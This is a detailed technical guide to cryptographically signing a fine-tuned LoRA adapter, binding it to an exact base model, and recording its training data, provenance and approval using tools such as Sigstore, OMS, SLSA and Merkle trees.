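| Organisational certificate | The company's certification authority, and whoever guards the private key | Sign under the certified name until verifiers reject the certificate | The signature and the certified name, given the root certificate, but not the date |
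| Hardware-held key | Whoever vouches for the public key, the device, and the people who can unlock it | Sign while in control of the device, but normally not copy the key | The same as for a bare key or a certificate |
| Keyless signing | The login provider, Sigstore's authority and log, and whoever controls the account | Sign as that account until the owner regains control, with a log entry for each signature | The signature, identity and date, given saved copies of Sigstore's root certificates and log keys |

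A bare key is easy to set up and suits a small team that can copy the public key to each server directly. Its main weakness is that the signatures have no reliable date, so if the key is stolen, the team can't use dates to tell its own signatures from the thief's. It would have to sign all its adapters again with a new key and use other records to show which old adapters were genuine.

Certificates let the company replace keys without contacting every server, because the servers only need to trust the authority. But the verification command that Maruseac and colleagues give for certificates takes a root certificate but not the expected signer's name. If the company uses its general root, someone in another department with a suitable certificate could sign a support adapter that passes verification. The company should therefore create a separate authority for signing adapters or check the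 name on the certificate separately. NVIDIA takes the first approach for agent skills, which users verify against a certificate it created for agent capabilities.

Certificates also expire. An auditor who checks version 7 after its certificate has expired needs to know that the release job signed it while the certificate was valid, but a bundle with only a certificate chain doesn't show when the job signed it. The company can send the signature file to an outside timestamping service on the day of signing and keep the reply as evidence of the date.

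A hardware device can hold the private key and sign data that the program sends it through an interface called PKCS #11. The key stays inside the device, but its security still depends on how well the company controls access to the device. Sigstore lets the user put the device's PIN in the signing command or in a file the command refers to. An intruder who finds the PIN in a build script can sign with the key without copying it. The finished signature doesn't show that the key was in hardware, so an auditor needs the company's device records to confirm it.

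### Keyless signing

Keyless signing uses a private key for only a few minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the release job first logs in with its own identity and receives a token. Sigstore's certification authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the identity to a new public key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The job signs version 7 and records the signature and certificate in the transparency log, which returns a proof that it contains the entry. The company no longer needs the private key after that, so it has no long-lived secret to protect.

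The certificate expires long before most people verify the adapter, so the verifier uses the time from the log to check that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. By default, the Rust verifier allows clocks to differ by up to 60 seconds. Keyless signing is the strongest of the four methods for an auditor because someone outside the company recorded the time in the log.

An insider who can run the release job can still produce a valid signature, and the log only makes it possible to discover that signature afterwards, if somebody looks. Sigstore therefore goes too far in arguing that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

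*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes an attack on Ultralytics, which publishes popular image-recognition software. In December 2024, the attacker took over the project's release workflow and used it to publish malicious releases with valid attestations. The attacker uploaded a later batch with a leaked access token, and those releases had no attestations. Investigators could use the missing attestations to tell the two batches apart, but checking attestations wouldn't have stopped the first batch.

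An entry in the public log also reveals who signed something and when. A company may not want competitors to see how often it updates its support assistant. Version 1.1.0 added support for private Sigstore installations, which keep the entries inside the company. Unless an outside party regularly receives copies of the log's state, the auditor then has to trust that the company hasn't rewritten its own log, which removes much of the benefit of having one.

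For version 7, keyless signing from the release job is the best choice if the company accepts the public entry. Otherwise, the company should use a hardware-held key with a certificate from a dedicated authority and an outside timestamp. In either case, it should keep the root certificates, the verification software and a copy of the workflow file as it was at signing. Five years later the repository may no longer exist, and an auditor could learn little from an identity that is only a path to a deleted file.

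### One signature for the whole set

The company could sign each of the six files separately, but then an attacker could combine files from different versions. Suppose version 6 used the same rank as version 7 but had `lora_alpha` set to 64. If the attacker puts version 6's configuration beside version 7's weights, the scale doubles from 2 to 4. Both files have valid signatures from the company, so checking each one separately wouldn't detect the swap. Red Hat describes this mixing as a drawback of signing files separately. Separate signatures also can't show that a file is missing, because nothing lists the files that belong together.

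With a signed manifest, the old configuration fails verification because its digest doesn't match. The manifest still contains a digest for each file. CoSAI points out that this lets users check only the files they need, for example when a publisher offers the same model in several formats.

Signing the whole folder as one archive would also prevent mixing. Red Hat objects that changing one small file would then require signing and distributing the entire archive again, which is a burden for a large model but trivial for a 13.6 MB adapter. A program can hash a file in pieces, and `model_signing` reads 1 MB at a time by default, so Red Hat is wrong to claim that verifying an archive requires loading the whole model into memory. For an adapter, the better reason to avoid an archive is that the server would have to unpack it after the check, and the unpacked files could change before the server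 loads them.

### When publishing a digest is enough

Some engineers consider signing unnecessary because a publisher can post a model's digest instead. Mistral, for example, has released models through magnet links, which peer-to-peer software uses to find files by their hash. Anyone who has the right link can also use it to check the download.

A digest is enough if the verifier receives it through a channel that the attacker can't change and only needs to know whether the files are the same. Suppose the company trains and runs version 7 itself, and keeps the approved root digest in a deployment file that two people must review before it changes. A server that compares the adapter with this digest, and also checks the file names, is well protected without a signature. It would also reject the older version 6, which a signature check alone would accept.

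The digest becomes less useful when the files or the records leave the company. A customer can't rely on a digest from the same website as the adapter, so every version needs a new digest from a trustworthy source. A hundred adapters updated monthly would need 1,200 digests a year, whereas one public key or expected identity works for every version.

Disputes are even harder to settle with a digest alone. If the company posted version 7's digest on a web page, it could later edit the page or deny having posted that value. An auditor with a signed manifest doesn't depend on the page. For an adapter that may come under investigation, the company should sign the manifest and also pin the root digest in the deployment file.

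### Adoption and current release

Version 1.0 of `model_signing` came out in April 2025, and OpenSSF published the format as a specification in June. Version 1.1.1, from 10 October 2025, was still the newest release in May 2026. The release notes describe 1.0 as the first stable version, but the package listing still classifies it as alpha software. A company that adopts it should save a working copy of the version it used, so that an auditor can verify old signatures even if later releases don't accept them.

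NVIDIA remains the clearest example of adoption. It has signed its NGC models since March 2025 and now also uses OMS for agent skills. IBM signs its Granite models, and its *Signature verification* page gives users the expected identity, which belongs to IBM's own login provider. The same page describes model signing as an experimental feature that may still change in incompatible ways. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the specification, reported that Google was working on a prototype.

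Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its creators had trained. Sigstore has proposed that hubs verify signatures on upload and display the result. A publisher can already include an OMS signature in a repository as an ordinary file, but this doesn't mean the hub has checked it. Anyone who downloads an adapter from a hub should verify the signature themselves.

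Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates signed models in Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines.

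## Tying an adapter to an exact base model

Version 7's signature covers six files but not the base model, so the adapter can pass every check and still be run on the wrong 16 GB base model.

### The same adapter on a different base

With s for the scale α/r, an adapted layer turns an input x into

y = Wx + sBAx

Suppose the server holds another base, with W′ in place of W. Its earlier layers also differ, so this layer receives a different input x′. The output changes by

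y′ − y = (W′ − W)x′ + (W + sBA)(x′ − x)

The first term comes from the changed matrix and the second from the changed input. BA appears in the second term, so the adapter's own contribution changes even though A and B have not. The trainer fitted A and B to the inputs that the original base produces, and nothing ensures that they suit x′.

Loading the adapter doesn't reveal the mistake, because the software matches tensors by name and shape. Mistral 7B comes from a different company than Llama 3.1 8B, but it also has 32 layers, and its query and value projections have the same shapes. Hugging Face's code gives them the same names too, so all 128 of version 7's tensors would load into it. C2PA, an industry group that develops signed records for media files, says in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that a LoRA adapter "will only work with that model", meaning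 the model it was made from. This is a fair warning about quality, but an adapter can still load into a different model if the tensor names and shapes match.

A mix-up within one model family is more likely and harder to spot. A base model and its instruction-tuned version have weights of identical shapes, and so do Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the adapter on the wrong model, the assistant might write fluently but occasionally get the refund period wrong.

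### What the adapter configuration records

PEFT's `adapter_config.json` has two fields for identifying the base model, `base_model_name_or_path` and `revision`. The LoRA example in Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* sets the first to `bert-base-uncased` and the second to `null`. Both fields are optional. A minimal configuration needs only the adapter type and the list of matrices to change, so an adapter can be valid without naming a base model.

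Neither field contains a digest. According to its source code, Hugging Face's library takes the name from the model the trainer has loaded and overwrites any name already in the configuration. If the two names differ, the library prints a warning and continues. It records a revision only if the trainer passes one when creating the adapter. A trainer can therefore download the base model at an exact commit, forget to repeat the commit when creating the adapter, and end up with `null` in the revision field. Anyone who reloads the adapter from that configuration gets whatever version of the base model is on the `main` branch that day.

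The name can also fail to identify the base model. If the trainer loads the base from a local folder, the field contains the folder's path, and one published adapter lists a directory in its trainer's Google Drive. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Proper way of saving/loading models for complex workflows* suggests overwriting the field by hand with a local path. Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service trains adapters, provides a conversion tool that fills the field with whatever base name the user types and never downloads the base weights.

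The field still matters because, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the Transformers library reads the name from the adapter's configuration and loads that base model automatically. An attacker who edits the name can make the server load a different model. Version 7's signature would expose the edit, but it can't make the name identify the base model more precisely.

Auditors should also check what "revision" refers to in server logs. When an operator passes a revision to the function that loads an adapter, the revision selects a version of the adapter's repository, not the base model's.

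### References from weakest to strongest

| Reference | Example | What can change without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `example/base-8b` | Every file, and possibly the owner |
| Branch | `main` | Every file, whenever the owner adds a commit |
| Commit | `3f9a…d210` | No file, unless someone finds a SHA-1 collision, but the owner can delete the commit |
| Digest of the full base manifest | `7be2…41c0` | File names, and any file that the manifest leaves out |

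A model name alone usually refers to the latest files on the main branch, so it is no safer against an ordinary update than a reference to that branch. A name also becomes less reliable over several years, because its owner may abandon it and somebody else may register it. The owner can also move a Git tag such as `v1.0` to another commit, even though the tag looks permanent.

A commit is much better, because Git computes its identifier from the path and contents of every file in the repository. Hugging Face keeps large weight files outside Git, but the commit includes a small pointer file with each one's SHA-256 digest, so it still identifies the weights. However, the identifier is normally a SHA-1 value, so the contractor's trick of preparing two matching versions could still work. The identifier is also awkward to check against a plain folder of model files on a server, where the Git history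 is missing.

The root digest in an OMS signature doesn't depend on a hosting service, and anyone with a copy of the base model can recompute it. The company should also keep the base model's whole signature file, because it lists the file names and the publisher's exclusions.

A container registry offers a similar choice between a tag, which can move to another package, and the digest of a package's manifest, which is fixed. The ModelPack specification from CNCF (2025), the foundation behind Kubernetes, defines how to package models in the container image format. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean advises attaching attestations from outside the package so that adding one doesn't change the manifest digest.

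A digest doesn't help anyone find the base model's files, so the record for version 7 should contain the model's name and commit for retrieving them and the root digest for checking them.

### The tokenizer, precision and quantization

If the tokenizer files' digests differ between the two manifests, the record has to show whether the server reads the base model's tokenizer or the copy in version 7's folder.

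Numerical precision is harder to establish because a server can change the numbers while loading them. Hugging Face's documentation shows how to add one argument to the command that loads an adapter so that the base model loads in 8-bit form. Every file on disk still matches its digest, but the server now multiplies by a rounded matrix Ŵ, so the layer computes Ŵx + sBAx.

The rounding can change a weight more than the adapter does. If a simple 4-bit scheme spaces its values 0.01 apart, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.005, which is five times the effect of an adapter that changes the same weight by 0.001. Rounding errors in thousands of weights partly cancel when the layer adds up its products, so the model's answers may hardly change, but the company would have to test this.

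The reverse mismatch is also possible. QLoRA trains A and B on top of an already quantized base, so they may partly compensate for its rounding errors. Running that adapter on the 16-bit base is a combination the trainer never used. The record should therefore give the precision and quantization method for both training and serving. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that signing the full-precision weights doesn't determine which quantized copy to accept. If the server loads a ready-made quantized file, the record therefore also needs that file's digest.

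### Several adapters at once

With two active adapters, each adapted matrix becomes

W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

In the earlier example, the base contributed 1.0 to one output number and version 7 contributed 2 × 0.3, for a total of 1.6. If the company also loads an adapter that makes the assistant more formal and contributes 0.5, the output is 2.1. Both adapters are unaltered and have valid signatures, but their approvers may never have tested them together.

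A list of the adapters in memory isn't enough to reconstruct such a combination. In Hugging Face's library, `set_adapter()` activates one adapter and leaves the others in memory, while `enable_adapters()` turns on all of them. The adapter name in the server's log doesn't identify the weights either, because PEFT removes the name when saving them and lets the operator choose any name when loading them. Version 7 will often appear as `default`, and hotswapping lets the server replace its weights with version 8's under the same name.

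Adding adapters together gives the same result in any order, apart from small rounding differences. Order matters with hotswapping, where the last adapter loaded into a slot replaces the previous one. It also matters during training. If the trainer created the formal-tone adapter while version 7 was active, that adapter depends on both version 7 and the base, so its record needs both digests.

The company can describe the combination in a short record like this, with invented digests:

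```
{
  "base": "7be2…41c0",
  "adapters": [
    {"root": "c41e…09b7", "slot": "default",
     "active": true, "scale": 2.0},
    {"root": "90d3…5f1a", "slot": "tone",
     "active": true, "scale": 1.0}
  ]
}
```

C2PA suggests two ways to describe an adapter in use. The first treats the adapter as the model and the base as one of its ingredients. The second treats the base and the adapter as an ensemble, which repeats some information but makes the dependency explicit. Only the second works naturally for two adapters, since neither is the whole model. C2PA has not yet published guidance on ensembles.

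### Formats that can hold the link

Several existing formats can include a reference to the base model. CycloneDX and SPDX are used for bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a product's components. For models, CycloneDX has ML-BOM and SPDX has an AI profile. The newest proposal is Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body.

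| Format | Where the base's digest can go | Intended use of the field |
|---|---|---|
| OMS statement | `subject[0].annotations`, or a file in the signed folder | General notes; any model file |
| SLSA provenance | `buildDefinition.resolvedDependencies[].digest` | Any input to a build |
| CycloneDX ML-BOM | `pedigree.ancestors[].hashes` | Any earlier component from which this one derives |
| SPDX AI profile | `verifiedUsing` on the base's entry, with a `descendantOf` relationship from the adapter | Any derived item |
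| C2PA | `hash` in the data of an ingredient | Any ingredient, with LoRA bases as a named case |
| IETF draft | No suitable field | `source_weight_hash` is for quantized copies |

**OMS.** The `model_signing` program doesn't write a base reference, and its commands in OpenSSF (2025) have no argument for a parent model. CoSAI suggests adding new fields to the statement, but ralphbean opposes adding anything to the OMS predicate that a separate attestation can express better. Without waiting for an agreement, the company can write the base's digest into version 7's settings file, and the current program will sign it with everything else.

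**SLSA provenance** fits well because it already describes a process and its inputs, and the base model is an input to the training run. Today's tools rarely record the base model, though. GitHub's standard provenance action lists the commit of the source repository but can't detect that a training script also downloaded a model, so the training job has to add the base model itself. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, so an auditor can't conclude from a missing entry that the job used no base model.

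**Bills of materials.** A producer can sign an SPDX document as an attestation with the model's root digest as its subject, as ralphbean describes, so Sharif goes too far in arguing that CycloneDX and SPDX "provide no cryptographic verification". However, a hash field normally holds the digest of one file, and the base model has several files. If the company enters the OMS root digest there, it needs to say so in a note, because an auditor would otherwise look for a file with that SHA-256 value and not find one.

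Of these formats, only C2PA's comes with specific advice for LoRA, which is to list the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients. One of its examples gives the same hash for a model's structure, parameters and training data, so the values are obviously placeholders. Another names SHA-1 as the algorithm for the parameter file, and an engineer who copied it could end up with a weak reference.

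In the IETF draft, Sharif mentions optional fine-tuning in the introduction but defines records only for training data, model weights, quantization, deployment and individual outputs. Each record points back to one earlier record, and the deployment record has a single `weight_hash`, but an adapter in use needs two hashes, one for itself and one for the base model. The draft had a stated expiry date of 2 October 2026, and anyone can submit such a draft, so it shouldn't be treated as a standard.

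A producer can record a digest of the base model in the adapter's record, but the common loading libraries don't compare it with the base in memory. PEFT does warn about mismatched names when someone creates an adapter, but a company that wants the digest check has to write it.

Two of these places suit version 7 because they hold different claims. The settings file specifies which base the server should use, and the SLSA record identifies the base the training job used. The digests will normally match, but if the company trains on one base and serves on a quantized copy, they will differ, and the auditor needs to see both.

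### CoSAI's maturity levels

CoSAI divides model signing into three levels of maturity:

1. Basic artifact integrity. The producer signs the model as a block of bytes, which ties its contents to the producer's identity. Version 7 reached this level when the release job signed the folder.
2. Signature chaining and lineage. The producer adds verifiable relationships between the model and whatever it depends on, such as the base.
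3. Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration. Signed records describe how the producer made the model, its properties and its compliance status, and software uses them to decide automatically whether the model may go into use.

OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) presents these as stages to adopt in order, starting with integrity. That order is sensible for a complete model but poor for an adapter, because a signed adapter can still behave in many different ways if its base isn't fixed. The company should add the base's digest when it first signs an adapter, which takes one extra line in a file.

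CoSAI also defines the second level loosely, with a description but no required field and no test for having reached it. One company could claim it for a signed configuration that contains the base's name, and another for a full root digest. An auditor who hears that a supplier does "signature chaining" should ask to see the reference to the base.

The adapter's signature need not cover the base's signature, though the term might suggest that it does. It would if the company put a digest of the publisher's signature file in its record. But if the publisher signed the same files again with a new key, the new signature file would have a different digest, even though the model had not changed. Using the base's root digest as the link avoids this, and the company can store the publisher's signature file separately.

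Some publishers don't sign their models. CoSAI says companies then need a fallback that preserves partial verification. A company can hash the base model on the day it downloads it and sign the resulting manifest itself. It can later use the manifest to check that the model is still the one it received, but not that the publisher released it.

### A two-signature chain for version 7

Often one team trains the large model and a separate team fine-tunes it, as Google (2025) describes. The chain for version 7 therefore has two signers who may never have been in contact:

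1. The publisher signs the base folder. Its nine files are four weight shards, an index, two configuration files and two tokenizer files, and its root digest is `7be2…41c0`.
2. The company downloads the base, verifies the signature against the publisher's expected identity, and stores the folder and signature file in its own archive.
3. The training job loads the base from the archive and writes a reference to it in version 7's settings file.
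4. The release job verifies the base again, checks that its root digest matches the settings file, and signs the adapter's six files. The adapter's root digest is `c41e…09b7`.

The reference in the settings file looks like this:

```
"base_model": {
  "name": "example/base-8b",
  "commit": "3f9a…d210",
  "oms_root_sha256": "7be2…41c0",
  "dtype": "bfloat16",
  "quantization": null
}
```

The server verifies both folders, each against its own signer, and then compares the digests. It can read the base's root digest from the signature file it has just verified:

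```
model_signing verify base-8b --signature base-8b.sig \
  --identity "$PUBLISHER" --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
jq -r .dsseEnvelope.payload base-8b.sig | base64 -d \
  | jq -r '.subject[0].digest.sha256'
```

If the result differs from `oms_root_sha256`, the server must refuse to load the adapter. This comparison is essential because the two signatures alone don't connect the folders. Suppose an attacker replaces the base with the same publisher's instruction-tuned model and its genuine signature. Both verification commands would succeed and the shapes would match, so version 7 would load if the server didn't compare the digests.

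The company's signature shows only that its release job named this base for version 7. To find out whether the training job used that base, the auditor has to rely on that job's provenance record and on how well the company protected the job.

### When the publisher changes one file

Three months later, the publisher finds that the model sometimes keeps generating text past the end of its answer. The publisher adds a second stop marker to `generation_config.json`, signs the folder again and uploads it to the `main` branch. Eight of the nine digests stay the same, including those of all four shards. The root digest changes from `7be2…41c0` to `e508…6a93`, and the old and new signatures are both valid.

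If the company had recorded only a name or a branch, a restarted server could download the new folder and load version 7 on it without any sign of the change. If the company had recorded a commit, the server would keep downloading the old folder. With the root digest in the settings file, a server that has received the new folder refuses to load version 7.

The refusal is reasonable even though only one text file changed, because the assistant may now stop earlier, possibly before a sentence about exceptions to the refund policy. The engineer can compare the two manifests and see that no weights changed, so W′ = W and the layers compute the same outputs for the same input. If a shard had changed instead, W′ − W would be nonzero in at least some layers, and the company would have to evaluate the adapter again and perhaps retrain it.

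The company can keep using the archived base, or it can test the adapter on the new one and issue version 8. Version 8 would have the same weight file as version 7 (digest `a97c…3b46`) but a new settings file, and therefore a new root digest and signature. Editing version 7's settings and signing them again under the same version number would be a mistake, because the company would then have released two different folders as version 7.

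A company with a hundred adapters on one base would have to make a hundred new releases after a change to one text file. It could instead keep the link in a separate attestation, outside the adapter folders, that lists the adapters it has tested on the new base. That needs only one new signature, and the adapters' root digests stay the same. But an attacker could delete the attestation or replace it with an old one, so the servers would have to require it and check that it is current. For a few adapters, keeping the link in the settings file is simpler, and the link is harder to lose.

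Whichever method the company chooses, it should keep the old base folder for as long as it keeps version 7's records. If the publisher deletes the old commit and the company has saved only the digest, an auditor can identify the exact base that version 7 ran on but can't rerun the model to reproduce a disputed answer.

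## Recording the training data and the approver

The base model's digest identifies the model that version 7 modifies. The assistant's refund policy came from the training data, and a person decided to release that version to customers. An auditor can't identify the training data or the approver from the weights, so the company has to record both during training and approval.

### One digest for a frozen dataset

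A commitment to a dataset is a value that fixes its exact contents, so nobody can substitute another dataset later. The simplest commitment is the SHA-256 digest of a single file. Version 7's trainer used 1,048,576 past support conversations averaging 2 kB each, which make a file of about 2 GB that an ordinary processor can hash in a second or two.

The training file has to be a snapshot of the support database. If the training script queries the live database instead, the same query returns different rows a week later, because customers delete accounts and staff add notes. The company should export the conversations once to a file with one conversation per line, make the file read-only, hash it and train only from it.

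For a dataset in several parts, C2PA suggests listing separate hashes for the training, test and evaluation data. Once all three are recorded, an auditor can search for conversations that appear in both the training and test data and so inflate the test score. Statistical analysis of the parts can't prove that nobody cherry-picked them, although C2PA claims it can. A trainer could try ten random splits and keep the one with the best test score, and its three parts would still look ordinary.

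If the company stores the snapshot compressed, it should record the digest of the uncompressed file. Common compression programs can write a timestamp into their output, so compressing the same data twice may produce different digests.

Only someone who has the whole training data file can check a single digest of it. If a customer asks whether her conversation was in the declared data, the company can't prove its answer without showing her everyone else's conversations.

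### A Merkle tree over 1,048,576 records

A Merkle tree solves this by applying the tree hashing used for large model files to individual records. Each record's digest is a leaf, and each parent is the digest of the two below it:

leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ record)

parent = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The symbol ‖ means joining the bytes. The different first bytes stop an attacker from passing off a pair of digests as a record. Each round of pairing halves the number of digests, so 1,048,576 (2²⁰) digests reduce to a single root after 20 rounds.

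Suppose the company wants to prove that a particular conversation is at position 6, counting from 0. The verifier hashes the conversation to get its leaf and then works upwards:

1. Combining it with the leaf of record 7 gives the digest for records 6–7.
2. Combining that with the digest for records 4–5 gives the digest for records 4–7.
3. Combining that with the digest for records 0–3 gives the digest for records 0–7.
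4. The verifier continues in the same way, covering twice as many records each time. The 20th step adds the digest for the second half of the dataset and gives the root.

The company supplies the position and one digest per step, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes of digests. The position determines whether each digest goes on the left or the right. If the result matches the signed root, the conversation was in the declared dataset. Without a tree, the company could sign a plain list of leaf digests, but the verifier would need the whole list, which is about 34 MB. Doubling the dataset lengthens a Merkle proof by only 32 bytes.

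Proving that a conversation is absent is harder. If the company sorts the records by conversation number, it can show two neighbouring records whose numbers fall on either side of the absent conversation's number. But this reveals both neighbours' numbers, and somebody must first have checked that the whole list is in order.

Sorting the training data also affects how the company records the training order. C2PA lists that order among the things an attacker could tamper with to poison a model. If a program shuffles the sorted data before training, the provenance record needs to include the shuffling code and its random seed so the order can be reproduced.

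### Guessing short records from their digests

A digest can't be reversed, but anyone can hash guesses and compare the results with it. Suppose each record contains only a seven-digit customer number, a date in the past year and whether the customer got a refund. There are 10,000,000 × 365 × 2 = 7.3 billion possible records. A modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 digests of short inputs per second, so it could try them all in under eight seconds.

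Complete conversations vary too much to guess from scratch, but someone who has a copy with the name blacked out only has to guess the name. If they also have a Merkle proof, they can check each guess against the first of its 20 digests, which is the leaf of the neighbouring record, usually another customer's.

The remedy is to add a salt, a long random value, to each record before hashing. With a 32-byte salt, an attacker would have to guess the salt along with the text, which is impossible in practice. Each record needs its own salt, because the first proof the company gave to a customer would reveal a shared salt and make guessing work again for all the other records.

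### Deletion requests and streamed data

Suppose a customer asks the company to delete the conversation at position 6 after version 7 has gone live. The company deletes the line, including its salt, and keeps only the 32-byte leaf. The remaining 1,048,575 lines and that leaf still produce the signed root, so the tree remains checkable. Nobody can recompute the single digest of the original file without the deleted line. The company's lawyers would have to determine whether data-protection law allows it to keep the leaf.

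The company must keep the old root for version 7, because that version's weights still come from the original dataset. If it trains version 8 without the conversation, that version gets its own snapshot and root.

A company could abuse a bare leaf by removing an embarrassing record and claiming that a customer had asked for the deletion. SLSA's *Source*, which sets requirements for managing source code, addresses the same problem in code repositories. It allows an organisation to remove history only for legal or privacy reasons. The organisation must document the process and should log each removal, and removal should require an administrator and at least one other trusted person. The company can apply these rules to its dataset and record the position, date and reason for each deletion.

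SLSA also explains why a Git repository is a poor place for such data. Each revision's identifier depends on the revisions before it, so removing one changes the identifiers of all those built on it. A training record that refers to one of these later revisions would then point to an identifier that no longer exists.

Streamed data has no finished file to hash before training. C2PA treats each chunk as an ingredient with its own hash. The trainer can build a Merkle tree over the chunks as they arrive, but the root is available only when the stream ends, and nobody can check it unless the chunks are stored. Version 7's data fits on any laptop, so the company should save the stream to a file, freeze it and then train.

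### What a training record needs

The dataset is only one input to the run. SLSA's provenance format has places for the others:

| Item | Place in the SLSA record | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit of the training code | `resolvedDependencies` | Look for bugs or undeclared data sources |
| Settings, such as the learning rate and number of passes | A file in the same commit | Repeat the run |
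| Random seeds | `externalParameters` | Reconstruct the data order or the starting numbers in A |
| Container image, by digest | `resolvedDependencies` | Find out which library versions ran |
| Filtering code and digest of the raw data | `resolvedDependencies` | See what somebody removed before training |
| Start and end times | `startedOn`, `finishedOn` | Match the run to server and access logs |

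SLSA recommends keeping settings in a version-controlled file instead of passing them separately, because anyone who checks the commit then checks the settings too. SLSA makes the start and end times optional, so the company has to require them itself. SLSA also treats the list of dependencies as unordered, so if the training data came in several files, the record should refer to a signed list that gives their order.

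Removing data can change an adapter as much as adding it, so the filtering steps deserve particular attention. Version 7's raw export had 1,300,000 conversations. The filter removed 180,000 that lacked consent, 61,424 that were duplicates and 10,000 that contained card numbers, leaving 1,048,576. If the filter had also removed every conversation in which staff refused a refund, the assistant might have learned never to refuse one. An auditor who has the raw export and the filtering code can rerun the filter and compare the output with the snapshot, though privacy rules may limit how long the company can keep the export.

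Repeating a training run with the same seeds may still produce an adapter with a different digest, even if everyone has been honest. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the small rounding differences build up during training.

### Who should sign the training record

If the contractor who trains version 7 also writes and signs the record, he can list any dataset he likes. He could hide 500 planted conversations by leaving them out.

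In SLSA's model, the platform that runs the job produces the record. A verifier must check values set by the user, such as the seeds, against what it expected, but trusts values set by the platform. According to an earlier version of the specification, SLSA offers "no option but to trust the builder". The platform here includes its software, hardware and staff, so a company that runs its own training servers is asking the auditor to trust its administrators.

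A training service's signed record can also include details that the service hasn't checked. The service can record which container it started, with which settings and when. But if the script inside the container downloads its own data, the service's only information about that data comes from the script, which the contractor wrote. Under SLSA, platforms should document any fields that come unchecked from the user's process. The company can mostly fix this by having the service hash the snapshot, give the job read-only access to it and block the job's network connection.

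The training service should sign the record of the run with a key that the training job can't access. The person who ran the job should sign a separate statement covering facts the service can't observe, such as where the conversations came from and whether the customers consented. SLSA requires verifiers to accept only specific pairs of signer and platform. For example, a verifier should reject a training record signed by the company's website team, even if the signature is valid.

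### Declared data and used data

A commitment fixes only which dataset the signer declared. If the contractor commits to the 1,048,576 conversations but trains on those and 500 more that promise refunds for 90 days, the root is still correct and every Merkle proof still verifies. The commitment doesn't show that the run read the declared data, or that it read nothing else. Showing that requires stronger evidence, such as hardware attestation or a repeated run.

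The SLSA format can't express the claim that the job used no other data, because it treats an empty field the same as a missing one. The company should add an explicit field for this claim. The field wouldn't prove the claim, but if the job did use other data, the contractor would have signed a false statement instead of leaving something out.

An attestation that includes training data lets users identify which dataset the producer named. CoSAI overstates this when it writes that users can identify whether a model "has been trained on a specific dataset." C2PA also overstates what a record can show when it offers the dataset's hash as protection against poisoning. The hash reveals only changes made after the snapshot. If an attacker contacted customer support 500 times last year to plant misleading conversations, the company would have hashed them along with everything else.

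The commitment is still useful because the contractor can't switch to a cleaner dataset once an investigation begins. It works best if he signs the root and puts it in a transparency log before training starts. Otherwise, he could train first and then choose which dataset to declare.

### The approval statement

Approval needs its own signed statement because it comes later than training and from different people. The company can define its own predicate type for it. For version 7, the statement looks like this, again with invented digests:

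```
{
  "_type": "…/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "support-adapter-v7",
     "digest": {"sha256": "c41e…09b7"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "…/adapter-approval/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "decision": "approved",
    "base_root": "7be2…41c0",
    "training_record": "b83d…7e10",
    "evaluation_report": "2f6c…d95a",
    "permitted_use": "customer support chat, English",
    "expires": "2026-12-08T00:00:00Z"
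  }
}
```

The approval record's subject is the root digest of the whole adapter folder, so the approval no longer applies if someone later edits `lora_alpha` or the chat template. The record also includes the base model's digest because the approvers saw test results for one combination of base model and adapter.

An approval is valid only for the permitted use. If the sales team wants to use version 7 to write offers, it needs a new approval even though the file is the same. SLSA applies the same principle to code, where an approval covers one context and moving the reviewed code to another requires another review.

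An expiry date forces somebody to review the approval. It also limits the damage if the company withdraws an approval and a server isn't notified. FINOS's *Tool release metadata v1* recommends a maximum of 30 days for the signed list of files that users may install, and 366 days for the list of trusted keys. Monthly approval would soon become a formality for an adapter that rarely changes, so version 7's approval lasts six months. An expired approval remains good evidence for an auditor, who needs to know whether it was valid when the server loaded the adapter.

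### One approver, two, or m of n

With a single approver, one stolen key or careless decision can put a harmful adapter into service. At the highest level of SLSA's source requirements, two trusted people must agree to each change, either the author and a reviewer or two reviewers. This protects against one bad actor, but work stops whenever either person is away.

An m-of-n threshold requires signatures from any m of n approvers. The Update Framework (TUF) uses thresholds to protect software updates. It divides signing into roles, and its *Roles and metadata* page explains that a root file lists each role's trusted keys and the minimum number that must sign.

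The following figures assume that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and that each approver is away 10% of the time, all independently:

| Rule | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that too few approvers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Requiring two of three signatures is slightly less secure than requiring both of two, but it blocks far fewer releases. These figures understate the risk of theft, because one phishing email could fool several approvers at the same company. Two signatures seem to be a common choice. The device-update tool described in *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold* requires two by default for production releases and always requires one for builds from the automated pipeline.

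A threshold treats all approvers as interchangeable, so two people from the support team could approve version 7 without anyone from security seeing it. in-toto handles this better. According to CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment*, a project owner uses a file called a layout to define the steps, who can carry out each one and how files pass between them. The company can make the support approval and the security approval separate steps with different keys. The layout can also require that the approvers receive the same file the trainer produced.

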